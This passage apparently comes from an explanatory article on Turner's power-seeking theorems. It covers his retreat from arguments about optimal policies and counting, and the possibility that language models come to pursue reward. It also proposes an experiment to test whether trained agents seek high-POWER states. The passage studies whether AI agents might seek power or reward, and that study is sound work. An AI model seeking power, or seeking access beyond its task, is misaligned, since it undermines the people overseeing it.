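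This means that a claim about most reward functions need not hold for most trained agents. Even if designers chose reward functions at random, the resulting agents' goals could be distributed quite differently. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about goals that a system uses in its own planning, but he now regards the focus on optimal policies as misguided.

He also now rejects simple counting arguments about what training will produce. A network that has learned a thousand sums of four-digit numbers could extend them to new sums in astronomically many ways, nearly all of them wrong. Yet trained networks often add new numbers correctly, because training is much more likely to produce some functions than others. The same objection applies to a uniform draw from the training-compatible set. Counting the parameter settings that produce each kind of behaviour would be more relevant,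 but nobody knows how to do that for a large network.

Turner's warning leaves open the possibility that some agents pursue reward. In 2025 he added that a language model learns about the world from text before reinforcement learning begins, so it could already have thoughts about reward that the later training reinforces. Whether this happens is an empirical question.

### Comparing POWER with behaviour

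A direct test would estimate POWER in an environment, train agents there and record whether they move towards high-POWER states. Thorstad's 2026 paper cites no study that does this. Song and colleagues' 2025 study of language-model agents measured effective empowerment instead. Its password result doesn't show that agents seek access they don't need, because logging in was part of the task.

The layout with the camp and the crossroads would make a useful test because POWER is higher to the north, but an optimal agent goes north only one time in three. One could train many far-sighted agents there, each with its own random rewards. If the trained agents went north much more than a third of the time, the theorems about optimal policies couldn't explain it, and one would have to look for the cause in how the agents learned.
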